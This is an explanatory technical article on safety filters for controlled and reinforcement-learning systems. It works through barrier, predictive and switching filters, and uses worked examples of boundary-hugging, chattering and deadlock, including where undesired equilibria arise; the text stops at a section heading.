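# Boundary-hugging, chattering and deadlock in agents controlled through safety filters

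## What a safety filter does and the three ways it can misbehave

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It passes, changes or replaces each command to keep the machine out of states its designers have prohibited, such as a collision or a fall. Engineers use these filters on robots, drones and cars. The controller can be a person or a conventional program, but much of the recent interest comes from controllers trained by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning.

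The filter runs in every control cycle. Sensors report the state of the system, such as a drone's position and velocity, and the controller uses it to compute a proposed action. The filter checks the proposal and sends on an applied action, which is the proposal itself if it is safe and a different action if it isn't. The applied action moves the system to its next state, and the cycle repeats. The difference between the applied and the proposed action is the correction. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brings many designs under one framework, divides the filter's work into monitoring, which tests the proposal, and intervention, which alters it. Both rely on a fallback, often something as simple as braking to a halt. The filter may never use the fallback, but it must keep it available from one cycle to the next.

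Filtering a learned controller's actions is easier than proving the controller safe. Reinforcement learning produces capable controllers but rarely any guarantee about them (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*). Proving safety in advance means checking every state the controller might meet, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables (Bastani, 2019, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*). Obstacles in an unfamiliar building add still more variables. A filter checks only one action, in the system's current state. Its guarantee also does not depend on the controller. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the fallback can keep the system safe from its starting state, the filtered system stays safe whatever the controller proposes. A team can therefore retrain the controller without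 redoing the proof.

### The safe set and the barrier rule

A safety filter must keep a system out of states from which failure is unavoidable, as well as states in which it has already failed. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no available action will prevent the crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control and proposes using the same kind of filter for generative AI. It gives the hypothetical example of a filter that changes an AI system's reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

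The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states without a crash, because it contains only states from which the system can avoid failure forever. The proofs behind safety filters aim to show that this set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in it stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a safe system as one whose safe set has this property.

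A barrier function h turns the set into a number. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed, for smooth h, that the set is forward invariant exactly when h does not decrease at the boundary, that is, when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. A controller built on that condition alone has complete freedom until it touches the boundary and then loses it all at once. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, observe that such control laws are discontinuous and may chatter. They impose a condition over the whole set instead, which in its simplest form reads

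dh/dt ≥ −a·h

where the decay rate a is a positive constant. (The general version replaces a·h by any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.) The rule limits how fast the system may approach the boundary, and the limit tightens on the way in. With a = 2 per second and h measured in metres, the distance may shrink by up to 6 metres per second when h is 3, by 1 metre per second when h is 0.5, and not at all when h is 0. Integrating the rule gives h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−at), and since the right-hand side never reaches zero from a positive start, neither does h.

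The rule also helps if noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the set. There h is negative, so −a·h is positive and h has to rise, which brings the system back towards the boundary.

### Barrier, predictive and switching filters

A barrier filter enforces the rule by solving a small optimisation problem at every cycle. Suppose the system obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u the applied action, f(x) the motion that happens without any input, and g(x) the way the input acts. Write p for the proposed action and ∇h for the gradient of h, the direction in which h increases fastest. The filter solves:

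minimise ‖u − p‖² over all actions u,

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −a·h(x).

The filter finds the action closest to the proposal among those that obey the barrier rule. The left-hand side of the constraint is dh/dt. This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u. Computers solve such programs quickly, and with a single constraint and no limit on u the solution has a closed formula. When the proposal already obeys the rule, the filter leaves it unchanged. Finding h is harder. Hsu and colleagues report that no general method exists for complex systems, and a function that only measures distance to an obstacle can require more braking than the motors can deliver.

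A predictive filter needs no explicit h. At each cycle it searches for a plan, a sequence of actions over the next several steps that keeps every predicted state within the constraints and ends in a small terminal set where a known controller can hold the system indefinitely. It picks the qualifying plan whose first action is closest to the proposal, applies that action, discards the rest and plans again. Some versions, including the one that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use, minimise corrections over several steps rather than one. If the search fails at some cycle, the filter can fall back on the rest of the last good plan. This method takes more computation while the system runs, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model that makes the predictions. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make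 the filter fail, and they add a recovery mechanism for that case.

A switching filter either passes the proposed action or hands control to a backup controller, rather than looking for the nearest safe action. In Bastani's version, model predictive shielding, the filter simulates one step of the learned controller, then the backup from the resulting state. If the backup reaches a known safe resting condition within a fixed number of steps without breaking a constraint, the proposal goes through. Otherwise the backup acts. In Bastani's running example, a cart with a pole balanced on it, the learned controller pushes the cart to the right as fast as it can, while the backup steadies the pole in place. The learned controller's freedom depends heavily on the backup. Bastani notes that if the backup can hold a robot at rest but cannot stop a moving one, the robot never moves.

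When states and actions are discrete, designers can do most of a safety filter's computation in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a "shield" from a safety requirement written in formal logic and a coarse model of the environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or corrects its unsafe choices.

### Two small models

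Two models that are simple enough to work through by hand show most of these problems. In the wall model, a point moves along a line towards a wall. The action u is its speed towards the wall, and h is its distance from the wall, so dh/dt = −u and the barrier rule is u ≤ a·h. The controller always proposes the same forward speed. The point has no inertia, so it reaches the commanded speed at once and needs no braking distance. Its distance from the wall is therefore a valid barrier function, which it would not be for the car above.

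In the disc model, a point moves in the plane with dx/dt = u, so that the action is its velocity. Its goal is the origin. A circular obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre at (0, 3), and covers the vertical axis from 1.5 to 4.5. A convenient barrier function is the squared distance from the centre less the squared radius:

h(x) = x₁² + (x₂ − 3)² − 2.25.

The controller proposes p = −x, a velocity that points straight at the origin and shrinks as the point gets near. Without the obstacle, this would take the point to its goal, the origin, from any starting position. The goal lies well inside the safe set, with h = 6.75. The disc blocks the straight path only for points behind it, in a 60-degree wedge that opens upwards from the origin, and those points have to go round it.

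### Safe without arriving

Boundary-hugging means that the system stays at or very near the boundary for a long time. For example, suppose a car's cruise control is set to a higher speed than that of the car in front. The controller keeps commanding a higher speed and the filter keeps overriding it, so the car stays at the minimum permitted gap for as long as the slower car is ahead. A driver may want this, but it leaves the car with no margin beyond the one the designers built into the safe set.

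Chattering is a rapid alternation of the applied action, usually between proposed and corrected values. It can occur in the wall model when a switching filter acts ten times a second, the controller always proposes 1 metre per second forwards, and the backup reverses at the same speed. At 0.05 metres from the wall, another forward step would carry the point through it, so the backup takes over and the point retreats to 0.15 metres. A forward step is then safe, and the point returns to 0.05 metres. The applied action switches direction at every step indefinitely, and the point never touches the wall. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe the general pattern as a controller that keeps proposing actions that would violate a constraint and a filter that keeps blocking them. To measure chattering, they divide each change in the applied action by the length of the time step and combine the results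 over a run into one number. In the wall example, each change divided by the time step is 20 metres per second squared.

Deadlock occurs when one or more agents stop at an undesired equilibrium, a state other than the goal where the filtered system comes to rest. In the disc model, this happens if the point starts at (0, 6), with the obstacle directly between it and the goal. The proposal points straight down. As the point nears the disc, the filter cuts its downward speed, but because the set-up is symmetrical, the correction has no sideways part to steer the point around the disc. The point stops against the side of the disc opposite the goal.

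None of these behaviours breaks the guarantee, because h stays at or above zero in each example, which is all that forward invariance requires. Leslie Lamport introduced the notion of safety in 1977 in work on the correctness of programs. As Ames and colleagues put it in their 2019 survey, safety requires that "bad" things do not happen, while liveness requires that "good" things eventually do. Forward invariance is a safety property, whereas reaching a goal is a liveness property. In both the wall and the disc model, a point can obey the barrier rule by standing still for ever, since dh/dt = 0 satisfies dh/dt ≥ −a·h everywhere in the safe set.

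A safety guarantee that holds for every possible controller also holds for one that proposes nothing useful, so it does not imply that the system will make progress. Hsu and colleagues joke that customers may return a robot that stays safe by never moving, and they recall early driverless prototypes that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

A safety filter can stop a system short of its goal even when the original controller would always reach it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a controller that brings the system to its goal from every starting point. Adding a barrier filter makes the safe set forward invariant, but some trajectories then come to rest beside a straight wall or a circular obstacle. Designers therefore have to specify progress separately. Ames and colleagues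 (2016) added the goal to the quadratic program as a soft requirement and kept safety as a hard one, so progress is assured only when the two do not conflict. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds further conditions to predictive filters to secure convergence, which the constraints alone do not provide.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much the filter itself can matter. A robot must travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The only shelter is a pocket in the side wall, where the backup controller drives the robot to wait. The simulation compared three filters, with the same controller and backup, over five trials with random starting conditions. Two of them, a switching filter of Bastani's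 type and a barrier filter built from the backup manoeuvre, kept the robot safe but sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. The robot kept moving, so this is not a deadlock in the strict sense, but it still failed the task.

The remaining filter, called gatekeeper, got the robot through. It is also a switching filter, but it looks for the longest stretch, up to ten seconds, that the controller could run before a safe switch to the backup. The simpler switching filter checks only whether the backup would work after one more step. Gatekeeper let the controller's proposals through on 87.5 per cent of steps, against 55.3 per cent for the simpler switching filter and 28.8 per cent for the barrier filter. Five trials of one scenario are a small sample, but the controller and the backup were held fixed, so the difference between arriving and not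 arriving came from the test each filter applied.

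## Why filtered agents settle at the edge of the safe set

Filtered agents hug the boundary for two reasons. The controller may keep pushing outwards against the filter, as with the cruise control set faster than the car ahead. Or the task's reward may be highest at the boundary, as for a racing driver who chooses to run close to the edge of the track because the inside of a bend is the shorter way round. Both can happen in one system, but they need different fixes. In the first case, the agent can leave the boundary once the controller stops pushing outwards, whereas in the second, a controller that gets better at the task will move the agent closer to the boundary.

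### A controller that keeps pushing

When a proposal breaks the barrier rule, the closest permitted action only just obeys it, so dh/dt equals −a·h. For a point with dx/dt = u, as in the disc model, the applied action is

u = p + c·∇h, with c = max(0, −(∇h·p + a·h) / ‖∇h‖²).

The correction c·∇h points directly away from the boundary and is just large enough to slow the approach to the permitted rate. The filter leaves the part of the proposal parallel to the boundary unchanged. Inside the safe set, −a·h is negative, so the filter slows the point's approach but never sends it back.

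In one example of the wall model, a point starts 2 metres from the wall with a proposed speed of 1 metre per second and a decay rate of 1 per second. The filter caps its speed at h metres per second, where h is the distance to the wall in metres. The point moves at the proposed speed for the first second, until h = 1 and the cap equals the proposal. From then on dh/dt = −h, so the distance shrinks as e^(−t), with t counted from that moment. It is 37 centimetres after one second, 14 after two and 5 after three. The filter's correction grows from zero at 1 metre to 0.95 metres per second at 5 centimetres. Eventually the filter cancels almost all of the proposed speed in every cycle, for as long as the controller runs.

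The decay rate changes how quickly the point approaches the wall but not where it ends up. With a = 5, the filter doesn't act until the last 20 centimetres, and the point is 5 centimetres from the wall after 2.1 seconds instead of 4. With a = 0.2, the filter acts from the start, and getting that close takes 18 seconds.

Designers usually want a filter that interferes as little as possible. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a "perfect" filter as one that passes every proposal that keeps the system inside the largest possible safe set. In the wall model, such a filter would let the point travel at full speed until it touched the wall after two seconds. A controller that pushes outward reaches the boundary sooner when the filter interferes less.

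Most barrier filters are more cautious than that. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a barrier function generally describes only an inner approximation of the largest safe set. An agent on the boundary of a barrier filter's safe set may therefore have some room before real danger. The amount of room depends on how close the approximation is, which designers often don't know.

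Learned controllers push outwards too, especially early in training. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) added a barrier filter to an undertrained driving policy in four simulated traffic scenarios. In 30-second runs, the policy alone caused an average of 7 to 28.6 collisions, depending on the scenario, and with the filter it caused none. In one example from the paper, the policy pointed the vehicle towards the left edge of the road and the filter turned the command only part of the way back, as expected from the formula above.

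The push toward the edge comes from the controller, so changing the controller can remove it. In the simulations in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a filtered system could at first come to rest at two points on the edge of a disc-shaped safe set. After training, no such resting points appeared and every trajectory reached the goal.

### A reward that rises towards the boundary

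The best path may follow the boundary even when the controller never makes the filter intervene. In the disc model, the shortest safe path from (0, 6) to the origin runs straight to the edge of the disc, follows the edge through 60 degrees, and then runs straight to the goal. Each straight part is 2.60 metres long and the arc is 1.57 metres, so nearly a quarter of the 6.77-metre path is in contact with the disc.

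Passing farther from the disc makes the path longer. Keeping 10 centimetres away adds 11 centimetres, and keeping 30 centimetres away adds 35. Giving up the last centimetre of clearance still shortens the path by slightly more than a centimetre, so an agent rewarded only for short paths has a reason to give up all its clearance.

The barrier rule limits the point's speed of approach as well as its position, so the best path the filter permits never quite touches the disc, though it gets very close when a is large. At a steady 1 metre per second, the shortest path would touch the disc after 2.6 seconds. With a = 1, the rule keeps h above 6.75·e^(−2.6) at that moment, so the point must still be at least 16 centimetres from the disc. With a = 5, the required clearance is a few thousandths of a millimetre.

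In constrained optimisation, if the reward can be increased from every point inside the permitted region, the best point must lie on the region's edge. A version of this holds for the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent incurs a cost for undesirable behaviour and its expected total cost must stay within a budget. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy that maximises reward without the constraint exceeds the budget, every policy that maximises reward within the budget has an expected total cost equal to the budget.

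The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the budget is 10, a candidate policy costs 6, and the best unrestricted policy costs 26. An agent can mix them so that 20 per cent of its (discounted) visits to states and actions come from the unrestricted policy. The cost rises to 10, which is still allowed, and the reward rises by a fifth of the gap between the two policies' rewards, so the candidate was not the best allowed policy. The same argument applies to any policy that leaves part of the budget unused.

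However, this theorem is about the edge of a budget, not the edge of a set of states. A policy could use its whole budget on a few deep incursions and stay far from every obstacle the rest of the time. Oh and colleagues point out that banning all failures is the limiting case of a zero budget. The theorem is then trivially true, because every safe policy has zero cost and so uses the full budget, however far it stays from the boundary.

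How strongly a filtered agent is drawn to the boundary depends on the task. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks inside a square wall. In one, the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and from many starting points the shortest path missed every obstacle. In the other, the reward rose with the car's speed around a circle and its closeness to the circle's edge. The circle lay inside the wall, so the car did not earn the most reward at the wall, but Oh and colleagues note that seeking more reward made the car more likely to hit it during unfiltered exploration.

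Learning algorithms do not always reach the boundary, even when the best policy lies there. Fan and colleagues compared their algorithm with two existing ones on a simulated navigation task. Their algorithm, which includes a term that pulls the policy towards the budget limit from either side, ended near the limit with the highest reward. The other two settled well inside the budget and earned less. Fan and colleagues do not claim that this ranking would hold on other tasks. They also show that using more of the budget increases reward locally only where reward and cost rise in the same direction.

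A reward that draws an agent to the boundary can also make it stop there. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) describes "degenerate parking", in which an agent trained to seek out a boundary reaches a safe state on it and stays there, because moving on would risk a penalty for entering unfamiliar states. The paper adds a reward for moving along the boundary and proves that, if this reward exceeds whatever the agent gives up by moving, an optimal policy that stays on the boundary cannot remain parked.

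### An unmodelled push and the cost of a margin

So far the point in the wall model has moved exactly as commanded. Suppose instead that something outside the model, such as wind or a sloping floor, pushes it towards the wall at a speed d. The filter still caps the commanded speed at a·h, so near the wall

dh/dt = −a·h − d.

The distance settles where the right-hand side is zero, at h = −d/a. With d = 0.1 metres per second and a = 1 per second, the point comes to rest 10 centimetres beyond the boundary, unless the boundary is a real wall, in which case the point hits it. Starting 2 metres away, the point reaches the boundary after 3.3 seconds.

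This happens because the rule requires a retreat only when the point is outside the safe set, at a speed proportional to how far outside it is. At 10 centimetres outside, the filter commands a retreat of 0.1 metres per second, which cancels the push. With a = 5, it commands the same retreat at only 2 centimetres outside.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, prove the general result that if a disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most δ, a system that starts in the safe set never goes below h = −δ/a. They were motivated by lane-keeping systems that had left narrow lanes because of small sensing errors, and by flying robots that had collided because of delays. The usual workaround was a buffer, but there was no theory for how large it should be.

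The result requires a limit on how strongly the disturbance acts. Kolathaya and Ames show what can happen without one, using the system dx/dt = −x + x²·u, where x must stay at or below 2. With no disturbance, u = 0 is safe because x always moves back towards zero. But if x starts at 2 and a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u, x grows without bound, because the effect of the disturbance grows with x². If the controller also adds −x² to u, a weaker guarantee holds and x stays at or below 2.25.

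A filter that acts at fixed intervals has a similar error even when nothing pushes the system. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, derive a bound for a system that sets its velocity directly and updates it every Δt seconds. After k steps, h is at least

(1 − a·Δt)^k·h(0) − μ/(a·Δt),

where μ is the largest error that a straight-line prediction of h makes in one step. The last term corresponds to −d/a, with μ/Δt as the push. In the wall model h changes in a straight line and μ is zero. In a circular room, with h equal to the squared radius less the squared distance from the centre, a point that moves at 1 metre per second and updates every 0.01 seconds can have h as low as −0.01 square metres when a = 1. If the room's radius is 1.5 metres, this is an overshoot of about 3 millimetres.

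If the push never exceeds a known size d, the filter can restore safety by adding a margin, capping the speed at a·h − d instead of a·h. Then dh/dt is at least −a·h even with the push, so h never falls below zero. Since a·h − d = a·(h − d/a), the margin is equivalent to moving the boundary inwards by d/a.

The main drawback is lost space. With d = 0.1 and a = 1, the point stops 10 centimetres from the wall when there is no push, and 20 centimetres from it when the push points away from the wall. The problem is worse in narrow passages. Between two walls, the robot can satisfy the rules for both sides only if the clearances add up to at least 2d/a, or 20 centimetres, so a robot with 15 centimetres of total clearance has no permitted action, not even standing still.

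A larger decay rate makes the margin smaller but requires harder braking. A vehicle that follows dh/dt = −a·h decelerates at a times its speed. At 1 metre per second with a = 5, that is 5 metres per second squared, the maximum for the car in the earlier stopping-distance example. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle would need 20 times as much.

Designers can also strengthen the correction without moving the boundary by a fixed amount. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), the violation is at most ε₀·δ²/4, where δ is the size of the disturbance and ε₀ is a number the designer chooses. For a disturbance of size 3, this bound is 2.25 in units of h when ε₀ = 1 and 0.225 when ε₀ = 0.1. The smaller value restricts the controller more, which may reduce performance, according to the paper. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety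 with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) replaces the constant with a function of h, which gives the designer more control over how far outside the safe set the guarantee extends.

None of these margins stops boundary-hugging. With a cap of a·h − d and no push, the point settles permanently 10 centimetres from the wall instead of at the wall.

### Why the barrier rule sets no time limit

The usual barrier rule is non-strict, so dh/dt may be zero at the boundary. The rule also doesn't refer to elapsed time. A point that slides around the edge of the disc forever therefore satisfies it, and so does a point that never moves.

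Han, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Finite Boundary-Layer Residence Certificates for Non-Strict Control Barrier Functions*, study this behavior using a boundary layer, the set of states where h lies between 0 and a small number ρ. They note that the non-strict rule does not limit how long a trajectory can stay in the layer without leaving. Even if the points where a system can come to rest are removed, a trajectory may still slide along the boundary for a long time or keep returning to it.

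A strict rule, which requires dh/dt > 0 everywhere on the boundary, can instead drive the system away from the edge. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) analyses a filter with a margin ε and proves that h rises whenever a·h is below ε/2, so the system stays strictly inside the safe set with high probability. The proof assumes that some action always satisfies the filter's condition with room to spare.

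Some machines have no action that raises h immediately. Han and colleagues use a wheeled robot that can drive and turn but cannot slide sideways, so it is underactuated, meaning that it has fewer independent inputs than directions in which it might need to move. When the robot is at the edge of the disc and faces along it, dh/dt = 2v·(q·e), where v is its speed, q points from the disc's centre to the robot, and e is the direction it faces. Because q and e are at right angles, dh/dt is zero for every speed and rate of turn. The non-strict rule accepts this, but the strict rule requires h to rise immediately, so it leaves the robot no permitted action, even though the robot could turn outwards and drive away a moment later.

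Strict inequalities can also leave the quadratic program without a solution. Suppose the agent proposes moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second, and the rule requires it to retreat at any speed above zero. No permitted action is closest to the proposal, because the agent could always retreat more slowly. A designer can require a minimum retreat speed instead, but that may exclude safe actions or leave no permitted action at all.

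### A limit on each stay near the boundary

Han and colleagues keep the non-strict rule for safety and add a separate condition to limit time. It uses an auxiliary function W of the system's state. W must stay between −M and M throughout the safe set, and inside the layer it must change at a rate of at least η per second in one direction or the other:

|dW/dt| ≥ η whenever 0 ≤ h ≤ ρ.

Every uninterrupted stay in the layer then lasts at most 2M/η seconds. Because dW/dt changes continuously and cannot take any value between −η and η, it keeps the same sign for the whole stay. W therefore rises or falls by at least η every second, and it can change by at most 2M during the stay.

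To enforce the condition, the designer chooses in advance whether W should rise or fall, and the filter adds the corresponding inequality to its quadratic program whenever the system is in the layer. Han and colleagues prove that this inequality does not conflict with the safety rule if some change in the input moves W in the chosen direction without changing dh/dt. Near an obstacle, such a change usually means sideways motion. Their proof assumes that the actuators have no limits, so with real motors a designer would have to check each case.

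They tested the method in simulation on the disc from the disc model, with ρ = 0.12, which gives a layer about 4 centimetres thick. They used three systems: one that sets its velocity directly, one that sets its acceleration, and the wheeled robot.

| System | What W measures | Longest stay, usual rule | Longest stay, added condition | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, sets velocity | angle around the disc | 18.8 s | 4.05 s | 15.7 s |
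| Point, sets acceleration | direction of travel | about 38 s, to the end of the run | 0.94 s | 7.85 s |
| Wheeled robot | heading relative to the disc | prolonged, no figure given | 0.97 s | 7.85 s |

The large reductions come from forced sideways motion. For the point that sets its velocity, the added condition requires W to fall by 0.8 radians per second at the disc's edge, which is a sideways speed of 1.2 metres per second, whatever the controller proposes. Because W has to fall, the point must go clockwise while it is in the layer. If it arrives just to the left of the disc's highest point, it has to cross over the top and go round by the right.

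Han and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the guarantee. An angle jumps by a full turn somewhere on the circle, and the limit covers only stays that do not cross that jump. A point could therefore circle the disc forever, satisfying the rule on dW/dt without leaving the layer. In the example where the point sets its acceleration, W is the direction of travel, which is undefined at rest. The added condition has no effect at zero speed, so it would not help a point that had already stopped at the boundary. The lowest recorded speed was 0.063 metres per second, just above the 0.05 required for the guarantee to hold.

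The limit also applies to each stay separately, so a robot that repeatedly spent 0.9 seconds in the layer and 0.1 seconds outside it would be near the boundary 90 per cent of the time without breaking the limit. The limit doesn't address rewards that peak at the boundary either. At 1 metre per second, an agent on the shortest path round the disc follows the edge for 1.57 seconds and turns about the centre at 0.67 radians per second. With η = 0.4 the condition would allow this path, as it probably should.

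### How long learned policies stay near the boundary

The controllers in these simulations were all designed by hand. Few studies measure how much time learned policies spend near the boundary. Fan and colleagues report how far a policy's cost is from its budget, which they believe earlier work on safe reinforcement learning had not done, but this gap cannot be converted into a distance from an obstacle. Oh and colleagues report returns and safety violations, and the driving experiments count collisions. A policy that always stays a metre from the wall and one that always stays a centimetre from it could score the same on all these measures.

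There are indirect reasons to expect learned policies to spend time near the edge of the safe set. Yang and colleagues filter a policy's actions during training and also reward it for obeying the barrier rule. They see it as an advantage that their method lets the policy explore more and get closer to the constraint boundaries. That claim is about exploration, so it doesn't show where the finished policy spends its time.

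The cause can't be identified from the time spent in the layer alone, so it would be useful to record the size of the correction too. A point pinned against the wall needs a correction almost as large as its proposed action in every cycle, while an agent that follows the disc's edge because that is the shortest path needs almost none.

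## How a barrier filter can stop a system short of its goal

In the disc model, a point that starts at (0, 6) stops behind the obstacle even though a safe route to the goal exists. Solving the filter's quadratic program by hand shows where a barrier filter can stop a system in this way. Whether the system stays there depends on how it moves close to where it stopped.

### Solving the filter's program

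Let v be the correction, so that the applied action is u = p + v. Let F(x) = f(x) + g(x)p be the unfiltered motion, meaning the way the state would change if the filter passed the proposal. Then

dh/dt = ∇h·F + b·v, with b = gᵀ∇h,

where gᵀ is the transpose of the matrix g. Each entry of b is the rate at which h rises per unit of one input, so b is the barrier's gradient as seen through the input. Now define

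η = ∇h·F + a·h.

η is the amount by which the proposal satisfies the barrier rule, or falls short of it if η is negative. The filter has to find the shortest v for which η + b·v ≥ 0.

If η is zero or positive, v = 0 meets the condition and nothing is shorter. If η is negative, split v into a part along b and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes v longer without changing b·v, so the shortest correction has none of it and must be a multiple of b. The smallest multiple that makes up the shortfall gives

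v = 0 if η ≥ 0, and v = (−η/‖b‖²)·b if η < 0.

The formula fails if b is zero while η is negative, because then no input can change h. Mestres and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that in every safe state some action satisfies the rule with a margin.

In the disc model the input is the velocity, so b is ∇h. Let a = 1 and let the proposal be p = −x. At (0, 5), h is 1.75 and ∇h is (0, 4). The proposal there is 5 metres per second straight down, which would make h fall at 20 per second, but the rule allows it to fall at no more than 1.75. The filter adds 4.56 metres per second upwards, so the point moves down at only 0.44. At (1, 5), a metre to the right, the proposal is (−1, −5) and the applied action is (0.93, −1.15). The filter moves the point right, although the proposal points left towards the vertical axis, because the correction points directly away from the disc's centre.

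### Where the filtered system can come to rest

If the controller would reach the goal from everywhere without the filter, the filtered system can come to rest short of the goal only on the boundary, where h = 0. When the filter makes no correction, the system can rest only where the unfiltered motion is zero, which is at the goal. When the filter makes a correction, the rule holds with equality, so dh/dt = −a·h. A system at rest has dh/dt = 0, so h must be 0.

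The correction must also cancel the unfiltered motion exactly. Since the correction is a positive multiple of b, and the input acts on the state through g, this means

F = −c·g·gᵀ∇h for some c > 0.

Mestres and colleagues prove that these two conditions, h = 0 and the equation for F, are necessary and sufficient for an undesired equilibrium. If the input can move the state equally in every direction, as in the disc model, the equation holds only where the unfiltered motion points out of the safe set at right angles to the boundary. The correction would not remove any motion along the boundary, so the point would move away.

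With fewer inputs, the filter can cancel only some motions. Suppose a boat's engine can push it north or south but not east or west. Then g·gᵀ∇h has no east–west part, so the boat can stop only where its unfiltered east–west motion is already zero. The filter cannot hold the boat at a boundary point where a current carries it east, whichever way the boundary faces.

The decay rate a does not appear in either condition, so tuning it cannot remove a stopping point. Replacing h with another valid barrier function that has the same boundary does not help either, because the new function's gradient has the same direction at the boundary and only c changes.

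For the disc model with p = −x, the proposal is parallel to ∇h at two points on the disc's edge, the top (0, 4.5) and the bottom (0, 1.5). At the top, ∇h is (0, 3) and the proposal is (0, −4.5), so p = −c∇h with c = 1.5, and the point is an undesired equilibrium. At the bottom, the proposal points away from the disc and towards the goal, so c would have to be negative, and the filter does not stop the system there.

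### Whether the system stays there

An undesired equilibrium matters much more if nearby paths lead into it, and some always do. Wherever the filter acts, h shrinks at the rate a, so the system closes in on the boundary. This means that −a is always an eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes motion close to the equilibrium. *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems*, by Chen, Mestres and colleagues, had already shown that at least one eigenvalue is never positive. The type of equilibrium then depends on the motion along the boundary. The equilibrium is stable if the system drifts back towards it from every direction along the boundary, and a saddle if the system drifts away in some of them.

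The disc model can produce either, depending on the controller. Let the proposal be

p = −(w·x₁, x₂),

where w is a positive weight on the sideways position. With w = 1 this is the controller from before. With a larger w, the controller first brings the point to the vertical axis and then takes it down the axis to the goal. Without a filter, it reaches the goal from everywhere for any positive w.

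At the top of the disc, the proposal is 4.5 metres per second downwards and the correction is 4.5 upwards. Now move the point a small distance s to the right along the edge. The correction still points away from the disc's centre, which is no longer quite straight up. It has tilted by s/1.5 radians, and so has a rightward part of 4.5·s/1.5 = 3s. Meanwhile the proposal pulls the point back to the left at w·s. The net result is

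ds/dt = (3 − w)·s.

The top of the disc is a saddle if w is below 3, because a small displacement grows, and stable if w is above 3, because the displacement shrinks. This threshold is c times the second derivative of h, or 1.5 × 2. Halving h would double c and halve the second derivative, so the threshold would still be 3.

The rest of the edge follows from the same reasoning. The filter leaves the part of the proposal along the edge unchanged, so a point held against the disc slides at that speed. With θ for the angle from the top of the disc, measured at its centre,

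dθ/dt = sin θ·(2 + (1 − w)·cos θ).

For w = 1 this is 2·sin θ, which is positive along the right-hand side. The point slides down the edge until θ reaches 120 degrees, where the proposal no longer points into the disc, and then the point moves straight to the goal. The top is the only undesired equilibrium. A point that reaches the edge 1.5 centimetres to one side of the top leaves the disc after 2.9 seconds.

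For w = 6, dθ/dt is also zero where cos θ = 0.4, 66 degrees either side of the top, at about (±1.37, 3.6). These two equilibria are saddles, and they separate the paths that get past the disc from those that don't. A point held against the edge anywhere on the arc above them, which covers 133 of the disc's 360 degrees, slides up to the top and stays there.

At exactly w = 3 the two saddles merge with the top. The linear formula then gives a rate of zero, but the full formula gives dθ/dt ≈ θ³ for small angles, so a displaced point drifts away very slowly. A point that starts 1.5 centimetres to one side takes about 83 minutes to get clear. A controller slightly on the good side of the threshold may therefore be almost as bad in practice as one that traps the point.

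Mestres and colleagues derive a test for circular obstacles that gives the same threshold. When the disc's centre lies on one of the controller's two axes, as here, their condition for a single saddle reduces to

w < 1 + d/r,

where d is the distance from the goal to the centre, r is the radius, and w is the ratio of the sideways rate to the rate towards the goal. With d = 3 and r = 1.5, the threshold is 3. An obstacle of radius 0.5 in the same place would have a threshold of 7, and the controller with w = 6 would get round it.

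Adding a safety margin can cause deadlock. If a designer enlarges the disc by 30 centimetres to allow for wind, so that r = 1.8, the threshold falls to 2.67. A controller with w = 2.8 would have got round the original disc, but it stops permanently behind the enlarged one.

A designer cannot tell from the unfiltered controller's convergence rates whether the filtered system will have a stable undesired equilibrium or only a saddle. The controller with w = 6 closes the sideways distance at a rate of 6 per second and the vertical distance at 1 per second. Swapping these rates gives the proposal −(x₁, 6x₂). The correction at the top of the disc is then 27 metres per second, and its tilt pushes a point displaced sideways by s outwards at 18s, while the proposal pulls it back at only s. The top is therefore a saddle, and there is no other undesired equilibrium. Mestres and colleagues prove that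 for any two negative eigenvalues, one controller with those eigenvalues has a stable undesired equilibrium and another has only a saddle.

### The decay rate decides who gets caught

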